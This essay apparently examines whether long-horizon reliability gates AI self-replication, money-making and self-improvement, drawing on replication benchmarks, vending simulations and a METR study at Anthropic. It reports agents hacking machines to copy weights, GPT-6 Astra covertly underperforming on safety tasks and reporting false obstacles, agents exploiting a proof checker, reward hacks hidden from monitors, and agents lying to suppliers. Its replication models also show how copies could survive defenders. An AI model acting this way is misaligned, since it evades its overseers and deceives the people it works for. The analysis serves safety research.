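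The argument test is stronger evidence on premise 5. Designing a good evaluation can take a skilled person days or weeks, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon might fail just because the task is too long. But scoring an argument presumably takes minutes. If models with such long horizons do worse than people on such a short task, the missing ability must be something other than reliability over long tasks.

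METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested whether Claude Opus 5.5, then unreleased, could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. This shows that METR considers this kind of reasoning relevant to self-improvement.

Judgement may lag behind because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best when a program can recognise a good result at once. A developer can run code within seconds, but may wait months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. If most of the recent growth in horizons comes from this training, that growth may carry over only weakly to judgement.

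However, this weakness may not last. Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. That is substantial progress for one year, although none of the designs was good enough that METR's staff wanted it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgement and compare it with the one for software.

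Data from OpenAI support the same conclusion, though less clearly. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six stages of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), agents did more at each stage between January and August 2026, but they still rarely did high-level planning. The figures measure how much work researchers delegated, which depends on trust and habit as well as the agents' ability. Researchers might choose the direction themselves because agents are bad at it, or because they enjoy doing it.

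### Learning on the job

The other main rival is the ability to keep learning while working. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, probably its best-known advocate, argued in his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. A language model may start out better than a new employee, but it won't improve over six months on the job as the employee does. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has made the related criticism that a language model no longer learns from the consequences of what it does once its training ends.

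An agent can learn a little during a task by reading the record of its earlier actions, and it can leave notes for later. Patel doubted that notes were an adequate substitute for learning. He compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

METR's measurements also largely leave out this ability, because people and agents both start its tasks as newcomers. The comparison is fair, but it excludes the advantage people gain from months in the same job, which made METR's own staff 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors.

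A long horizon could make up for some of this. If an agent always works as a newcomer, a job that takes an experienced employee an hour is effectively a 5-to-18-hour job for the agent. To make up the difference, the agent's horizon would have to double 2.3 to 4.2 times, which would take 8 to 15 months at the current pace measured by METR. An agent with a long enough horizon could learn the whole project again for each job, if the files contain what it needs to know. But much of what an experienced employee knows, such as why the team abandoned an earlier design, may never have been written down.

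Patel also thought that AI systems able to learn on the job would have dramatic effects, since copies of one model could work in many different jobs and pool what they learned. If so, learning on the job would itself be a keystone capability, and possibly a better candidate than long-horizon reliability, because an agent that learns from its errors would become more reliable as it worked.

### When the claim becomes true by definition

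Failures of judgement and learning also shorten an agent's horizon. An agent that spends a month on a hopeless research question fails the month-long task, however carefully it runs the experiments. So does one that can't learn how an unfamiliar laboratory works. A supporter of premise 5 can therefore say that judgement and learning are parts of long-horizon reliability, not other candidates for the missing ability.

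The reply is partly convincing. Choosing a hopeless question is an error, and a good researcher would notice it after a week and choose another. METR's typical long task, debugging a complex system, already requires an agent to learn from what it has tried. METR's note also mentions a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. That argument makes sense only if the horizon eventually reflects every ability needed for work.

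Taken that far, however, the reply makes the premise true by definition. If anything that prevents an AI from completing a long project counts as a lack of long-horizon reliability, then poor vision, bad taste in research questions and ignorance of chemistry all count. Premise 5 would then mean only that AI systems cannot replicate, acquire resources or improve themselves until they can complete the work involved.

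Defining long-horizon reliability narrowly, as carrying out a given plan without uncorrected slips, avoids this problem. Premise 5 can then be tested against evidence, but GPT-5's results count against it. The model almost never slipped in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, yet its horizon on METR's tasks was only a few hours.

Another option is to keep the broad ability but fix its measure in advance, for example as METR's time horizon on software tasks with checkable answers. The claim is then testable, because it predicts that a candidate capability will arrive when that horizon reaches a stated length. Rein's 40-hour heuristic for AI research, which he gave on AXRP, comes close to a claim of this kind.

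Such a forecast can succeed even if the horizon is not the cause. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability tracks something related to capability but not identical to it. The horizon may be a good indicator while judgement, learning and perception improve alongside it, and a misleading one once they fall behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes slower growth on real work, which may be an early sign of this. Even a very long horizon would leave doubt about what an AI can do. According to METR's note, METR has no tasks that could show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone.

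The kind of help that agents still need would be more informative. If people mostly stepped in to correct slips by OpenAI's agents, such as a wrong file name or a forgotten instruction, the agents lacked reliability in the narrow sense. If people mostly told an agent that it was pursuing the wrong idea, the agents lacked judgement. If people mostly explained how things work at OpenAI, the agents lacked what an employee learns on the job.

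## Do replication and resource acquisition need long runs without errors?

Replication and resource acquisition are easiest to assess together, as one loop. A copy of an AI system obtains money, pays for computing power, sets up another copy, and keeps running while the new copy does the same. METR calls the danger "rogue replication". In its threat model, a system first gets outside its developer's control through theft, open release or its own escape. The copies then acquire money and computing power, multiply, and avoid shutdown.

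The many steps such a population would take over a year don't all belong to one task. If they did, the compounding formula would make success practically impossible. If a mistake ends one copy, the others keep running, and many mistakes would only waste some of a copy's time or money. The reliability each copy needs therefore depends on how long it must last.

### Scores on the parts of the loop

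*RepliBench*, which the AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides replication into four components, from obtaining resources to keeping hold of new computers, and tests them with 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 when only the hardest version of each family counted.

The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is a lenient standard. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 7% of the time scores 50%. This standard makes sense for opening an account, since an agent can try another provider after a failure, but much less sense for taking weights from a guarded laboratory, where the first failure may raise an alarm.

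Models did best where a service had a clear interface, such as a website for renting servers. They failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies require, although the AI Security Institute expected quick progress there because better image generators were released after its tests. Some failures were due to unreliability, such as ending a run early or reporting a task as complete without having taken any action. In other cases, a model detected that its environment was simulated and refused to continue, so the scores may understate its abilities.

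The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at replicating onto that computing power and keeping access to it. The report found no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to.

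An agent can score well on each stage of a task and still have a low chance of completing the whole task. If it passes each of four stages 60% of the time, it gets through all four on the first try only 13% of the time. With three tries at each stage, its chance rises to 77%. But the tries have to go unnoticed, since the UK AI Security Institute points out that real replication requires several actions in sequence without detection. The institute's test tasks are also simpler than the real ones.

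### Has any system joined the parts?

In Palisade Research's May 2026 study, *Language models can autonomously hack*, agents broke into other computers on a test network, copied a model's weights onto them and started a working copy. A successful copy could then do the same to another machine. The last column of the table is 1 divided by the success rate.

| Agent | Weights it copied | Success per attempt | Average attempts per new copy |
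|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen | 33% | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen | 6–19% | 5–17 |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied Qwen, an open model whose weights anyone can download, rather than themselves. Their own weights are in their developers' guarded systems. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install a different model. It also applies only to the first generation, because the copies are Qwen models and would presumably succeed at rates closer to Qwen's own.

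Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) repeats a description of the study as the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication, though the title of a 2025 paper had already claimed self-replication without human intervention. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the target machines were deliberately vulnerable. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

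The agents took over other people's computers, so they also skipped two parts of the loop, earning money and passing identity checks. An AI system inside an AI company could skip more, because the weights and computing power are already there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, which are copies that run without the company's permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training that rewards agents for pursuing a solution by any means they can find. The great weakness of such a deployment is that a single company owns every machine it runs on and can search or switch off all of them.

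No published test seems to show an agent earning money, using it to pay for a computer, and setting up a copy that also earns money, all without help. Most replication tests leave out earning, so the evidence on earning has to come from elsewhere.

### A simulated year in business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, partly because many scenarios of dangerous AI require a system to acquire capital. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order by email, restock the machine and set prices. These tasks are simple, but a run can last 2,000 messages. They ran each model five times and scored it by its net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

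| Model | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model had more than twice the human's net worth on average, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Net worth also overstates what the agents could spend, because it includes unsold stock, which a copy couldn't use to rent a server. Only one of the ten runs of the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash.

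The failed runs usually began with the same small mistake. An agent received an expected delivery date, assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, and got an error when it tried to stock them. It only had to wait a few hours. Instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, saw that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a financial crime. After the same mistake, o3-mini eventually began describing its actions in words instead of calling the tools, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory only once, too early, then sent its supplier increasingly violent legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Agents rarely recovered, but one running Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, wrote hundreds of despairing messages, then noticed the date on a delivery email and started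 selling again.

The best models of 2026 have largely stopped derailing on this kind of test. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a full simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and adds suppliers who cheat or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 in cash (±$1,074, or 7%), and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (±19%). According to Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year without getting worse, and to get good prices from suppliers.

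Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would still earn about $63,000 in the year, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Since Astra kept going all year, the remaining gap must come mostly from how well it ran the business, including the prices it paid and the products it chose.

Newer models don't always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of November 2026, came only 12th, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test, recalled the paper about it, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. If long-horizon reliability were the main limit on earnings, we would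 expect the ranking to follow general capability more closely.

Comparisons with simple programs give a similar but less clear result. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash. Most models went bankrupt. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million in their best runs, but no model matched a program that followed fixed rules. In *AutoVend* (2026), four of five agents earned less than a rule-based program for managing stock. In *CEO Arena* (2026), a rule-based chief executive competed with eight models, came fourth and never went bankrupt in 24 attempts.

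The program with fixed rules never gets confused or forgets what it is doing, and its author already knew a good deal about running the simulated business, which the agents had to work out from noisy data. The results can't show how much each advantage contributed to the program's lead over the agents. They do show that steady earning may not require much intelligence once somebody knows what to do. An agent that found a working routine could write it as an ordinary program and let that run the business.

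### Real goods and real customers

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the experiment into the real world by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, but it lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model, though it saw clear ways to fix most of the failures.

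The shop later became profitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* attributes this to newer models and better tools, but reports that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still ran into legal trouble. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that an agent running a similar shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom began with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

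People did much of the work in these shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company may, for a fee, help its agents with ordering and with physical tasks such as restocking. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Backlund and Petersson later signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. A copy outside human control would have nobody to sign a lease for it. The shop's rent alone, at $7,500 a month, would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months.

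The closest test of whether AI can earn money on its own is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* from December 2026, in which models think of a business, build a website and sell to real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
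|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent the least. It calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Astra also read a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served.

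These are failures of judgement, and we can't learn much from 77 hours about staying on course for months. Most new businesses would also lose money in their first three days. Fable 5.2 may not have been far from breaking even. Faisal reports that 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements led to a sale, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its revenue would have risen from $698 to about $1,640. If the extra orders cost nothing to fill, that increase would have covered all but about $70 of its five businesses' combined loss.

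The businesses also started with bank accounts, debit cards and a way to take payments. An escaped copy would have to obtain these itself, and in 2025 *RepliBench* found that models could not pass the necessary identity checks.

### How long must a copy last?

A simple growth model shows how reliable the copies would have to be. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that each copy has a surplus of $20 a day after paying its running costs, and that a new copy costs $400. Each copy then founds an average of

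λ = 20/400 = 0.05 new copies a day

Let μ be the daily failure rate, the rate at which copies stop for good, through their own mistakes or because somebody shuts them down. If the population starts with N₀ copies, its expected size after t days is

N(t) = N₀ e^((λ − μ)t)

The population can grow if μ is below 5% a day. Since the average life of a copy is 1/μ days, an average life of just over 20 days is enough. A copy must, on average, earn the price of one replacement before it fails.

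A population that grows on average may still die out early through bad luck. The next thing that happens to a copy is either that it fails, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or that it founds a new copy, with probability λ/(λ + μ). After a founding there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out for the whole line to end. If q is the probability that a single copy's line dies out, then

q = μ/(λ + μ) + q² × λ/(λ + μ)

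When μ is less than λ, the solution is q = μ/λ. At a failure rate of 4% a day, one copy's line dies out with probability 0.8. Ten copies' lines all die out with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

| Daily failure rate | Average life | Time for the population to double | One copy's line dies out | Ten copies' lines all die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 days | 17 days | 20% | practically never |
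| 2% | 50 days | 23 days | 40% | 0.01% |
| 4% | 25 days | 69 days | 80% | 11% |
| 5% or more | 20 days or less | never | 100% | 100% |

At a failure rate of 4% a day, only about one copy in two million would run for a whole year, but ten copies would grow to about 385 on average. Replication therefore needs copies to last long enough on average, which is a much weaker requirement than running without errors. In this model, premise 2 is false for the population as a whole, because an uncorrected error usually ruins one copy without ending the project.

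The requirement is still fairly demanding. If a copy takes 1,000 actions a day, a failure rate of 5% a day allows one fatal error in 20,000 actions. An error is fatal only if it ends the copy and nobody repairs it, so a lost sale or a badly written email doesn't count. Copies could also restart one another after a crash, which would lengthen their average life without making any single copy less error-prone.

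The 20-day threshold is optimistic because in the model a copy can start another at any time, even on its first day. If each copy must first save the full $400, it has to survive 20 days before it can start another. The population then grows only if the failure rate is below about 3.5% a day, which means an average life of at least 29 days. Copies could avoid the delay by pooling their money, but then their accounts would be linked.

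The price of a new copy matters as much as errors do. If a copy cost $4,000 instead of $400, it would need to last 200 days on average. If each attempt to set up a copy cost $400 and only a third succeeded, the average would need to be 60 days. With stolen computing power, a copy costs almost no money, and the number of attempts matters instead. An agent with Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33% would have to make more than three attempts, on average, before somebody stopped it.

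The surplus may be the hardest part to get. GPT-6 Astra's simulated shop made about $41 a day. If a copy needs one graphics chip around the clock, as Palisade's smaller Qwen model might, and the chip rents for $2 an hour, the rent is $48 a day. The copy then loses money unless it uses the same chip to run several businesses. When the surplus is negative, the population can't grow through its earnings, however rarely the copies fail.

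### When one failure endangers every copy

The model assumes that copies fail independently. Without this assumption, something closer to error-free operation can become necessary again.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as Li and Hai found for voting, and even different models misread the delivery dates in Vending-Bench in the same way. Suppose that, of the 4% daily failure rate, 3 percentage points come from independent failures and 1 point from events that end every copy at once, such as a change in a payment service that none of them can handle. The population's expected size grows as before, but its chance of lasting a year is now at most 2.6%, however many copies there are. A population of varied models would be safer from shared errors, as would one whose copies rewrote their own scaffolds differently, though some of the changes would make copies worse.

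Defenders can also learn from each failure. Suppose a population starts with ten copies and a failure rate of 2% a day, and defenders learn enough from each copy they catch to raise that rate by 0.01 percentage points. After 300 losses the failure rate reaches 5%, equal to the copying rate, and growth stops at about 170 copies. The population then shrinks, and further losses speed up the decline. Copies can learn too, so the outcome depends on which side adapts faster. Growth also makes the population easier to notice, since more copies rent more machines and deal with more people.

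The third danger is that one copy's capture reveals others, through a shared account, a common supplier or messages between copies. If every captured copy leads defenders to an average of m more, and those lead to others in turn, each original failure removes 1/(1 − m) copies. The condition for growth becomes

μ < λ(1 − m)

With m at 0.5, each copy would have to last 40 days on average if left alone, and with m at 0.8, 100 days. Once m reaches 1, a single capture can bring down the whole network, so a copy must avoid any mistake that leads to its detection. This is much closer to the strict reading of premise 2.

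Dishonest trading could increase this risk. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for, while Opus 5.5 invented prices and claimed earlier suppliers had charged them. In a simulation this may only raise profits, but a real supplier who notices can complain to a bank or the police, and an investigation of one copy's accounts could lead to the other copies.

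A model escaping from its developer may need a long run without a detectable error, even if its later growth does not. It has no other copies to fall back on, and a failed attempt could lead the developer to strengthen its defences against later ones. Open models don't need to escape, because their weights are already public.

### Steady earnings and a single large gain

Copies that live on steady earnings have little room for large mistakes. At a surplus of $20 a day, one worthless purchase of $500 uses up 25 days of earnings, and a copy with only $500 in reserve would be bankrupt. This is roughly what happened in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where a few absurd purchases outweighed whatever the agent did right. Small pricing errors are much less dangerous because the next day's sales can make up for them.

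A simple conventional program that blocks any payment above a set limit can guard against ruinous purchases. This safeguard doesn't require a more reliable model, so it counts against premise 3. But it wouldn't help an agent that loses money slowly through bad prices, or one that stops doing business, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in its worst run.

A system could instead try for one large gain, such as a theft or a lucky investment. This can work even if most attempts fail, as long as each attempt uses few resources and doesn't expose the system. At the typical falling hazard rate that Ord describes, an agent completes about 6% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon. Twelve independent attempts at tasks of that length would give it a slightly better than even chance of at least one success.

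A gain of $100,000 would pay for 250 copies at $400 each. Even at a failure rate of 4% a day, the chance that all 250 lines would die out is practically zero if failures are independent. But they may not be independent, because the money would come from one source, perhaps with a victim looking for it, and the copies would share a financial trail from their first day.

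## Does self-improvement need long runs without errors?

To improve itself without human help, an AI system would have to do enough of an AI laboratory's work to produce a better model. The stages of that work differ greatly in how soon an error shows and how much has been wasted by then. The table gives rough orders of magnitude.

| Stage | When an error usually shows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
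| Choosing a research direction | After months, or never if nobody tries the alternative | Everything spent on the direction |
| Writing code | Within seconds if the program crashes, much later if it runs but gives wrong results | A few minutes, or every experiment that used the code |
| Small experiments | Within hours or days | A little computing time |
| Preparing training data | Often only once the trained model behaves oddly | Possibly a new training run |
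| Full training run | Within minutes for a crash, after weeks for a poor design | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Reinforcement learning | Within days if scores fall, much later if they rise for the wrong reason | A repeat of the stage |
| Evaluation | Sometimes only after release | A faulty model in use, and wrong decisions about the next one |

Crashes are a less serious problem in a full training run than a bad design or bad data. The software saves the model's weights at intervals, so engineers can restart from the last copy after a crash, but restarting doesn't fix the design or the data. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* reports that Google announced a model called Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and later abandoned it. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that training such a model costs up to $400 million.

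Errors in reinforcement learning are harder to see. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set up and monitor them. People can watch the scores rise without seeing which bad habits the model is learning.

### One success among many attempts

Research can succeed with unreliable workers when failures use few resources and successes are easy to recognise. Suppose an agent proposes ways to make training more efficient, and only one proposal in 20 works. If the proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of m works is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 64% for 20 proposals and 95% for 60. The laboratory keeps the one that works and loses some computing time on the others. An agent that fails 95% of the time can therefore be very useful, so premise 2 is false for this kind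 of work.

However, the test that picks out the successes has to be good. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are good, and the test accepts 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. It will accept 16 good ideas and 49 bad ones, so about three-quarters of the accepted ideas are bad. If the bad ones passed by chance, repeating the test on those 65 ideas leaves about 13 good ones and two or three bad ones, and takes only 65 more tests. But if they passed because of a flaw in the test itself, they would pass again.

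Even a proof checker, which looks like the ideal test, can have such a flaw. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical problems. They solved 37 in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw that made the checker accept invalid proofs, and news of it spread through the agents' shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, the checker suddenly began accepting proofs for the remaining problems. Researchers had told the agents not to cheat, and most of the agents never learned of the flaw. Only 14% used it, some after first holding back. Another 24% refused, and some of those reported the others.

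Selecting the best of many attempts makes this worse. If an attempt is truly successful with probability p and fools the checker with probability f, the share of accepted results that are false is

False share = f / (p + f)

On an easy problem, p is much larger than f, so only a small share of the accepted results are false. On a problem at the edge of what the agents can do, p may be one in 10,000. If one attempt in 1,000 exploits a flaw, about 91% of the accepted results would then be false, and more attempts would not change that proportion. The discoveries that matter most to self-improvement are likely to be this difficult.

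### When every part has to work

The economist Michael Kremer described work of a very different sort in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named his model after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Leaving out capital and the size of the workforce, it is

Output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output if every task goes perfectly and each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Kremer assumed that several mediocre workers can't stand in for one good worker, which is exactly what they can do in the search for a promising idea.

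In this model, doing one task better adds more to output when the other tasks are done well. If nine of ten tasks are done at 99% quality and one at 50%, output is 46% of the maximum, and raising the weak task to 99% adds 45 percentage points. If the other nine were at only 90%, the same improvement would add 19 points. So as AI gets better at most of a laboratory's work, the parts it still does badly matter more.

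Building an AI model is more like Kremer's product, where one weak factor lowers the whole result, than like a search, where only the best attempt counts. A laboratory can try a hundred designs and keep the best, but the model it then trains needs sound data, correct code and suitable rewards together. Excellent data will not make up for a reward that reinforces the wrong behaviour.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an error of this kind at Google. Models in reinforcement learning often engage in reward hacking, which means finding shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in one run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, words associated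 with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the silent ones roughly quadrupled and the openly mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest. Google could identify the cause because it had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

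The run was small and contributed to no production model, so it did little damage. But greater reliability over long tasks would not necessarily prevent this kind of error. An agent could carry out every step of its plan for such a run, see the number it was tracking improve, and report success. It would catch the error only if it doubted the number. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of avoiding training directly against its monitors. Such training would push models to hide what the monitors look for.

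### How a defect could reach the next model

Models write code for their successors, produce their training examples and grade their answers. A model that has learned to silently take shortcuts could overlook the same shortcuts when it grades the next model, and so reward them. A fault can also spread to other behaviour within the same model. Financiarul reports that after Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes, the model became more willing to break rules in new simulations.

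Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions on safety tasks and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. When they gave it matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the hidden scoring criteria on those framed as capabilities work but only 10% on those framed as safety research. In most of the original sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

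Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model judged the tasks dubious and underperformed instead of openly refusing. Even so, a laboratory that relied on such a model would build the model's successor faster than it learned to check it, and might not notice.

A simple calculation shows how much inheritance matters. Suppose a model has D hidden defects, a proportion r of them passes to its successor, and each generation adds d new ones. Then

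D(next) = r × D + d

Suppose each generation adds d new defects, and each existing defect leads to an average of r defects in the next generation. If r is below 1, the number of defects settles at d/(1 − r). With ten new defects per generation, that is 20 if half of the existing defects pass to the next generation and 100 if 90% do. But if defects make a model worse at finding defects, each defect may lead to several more. Once r exceeds 1, the number grows with every generation, however few new defects each one adds. A chain of self-improving models can therefore continue despite many errors, as a population of copies can, provided each generation removes old defects faster than they multiply.

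### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of AI's part in AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

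METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

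Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on choices in the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Slow progress in that period would make the later acceleration look larger.

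METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, again with a lot of uncertainty. Given the 1.9 figure, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share has grown since.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and a company does not speed up by the same factor as its individual employees.

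METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of building a model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding similarly in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

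Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that it had based them on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so readers of the public version have to trust METR's judgement.

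In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

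Other companies may not have seen the same effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, found no significant end-to-end speedup in the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

### Could more spending explain the speed-up?

AI companies have also had far more money to spend during the same period. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Companies use this revenue to buy chips, train better models on them, and earn more revenue from those models. On this view, much of the progress that looks like AI improving AI comes from companies having more money to spend.

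METR answered that it was confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. This is a good answer about training compute, which was already growing before October 2025, so only faster growth in it could explain the acceleration. However, money can also buy experiments, data, staff and running time for agents. METR had data on several of these, but readers can't see how much each contributed because of the redactions.

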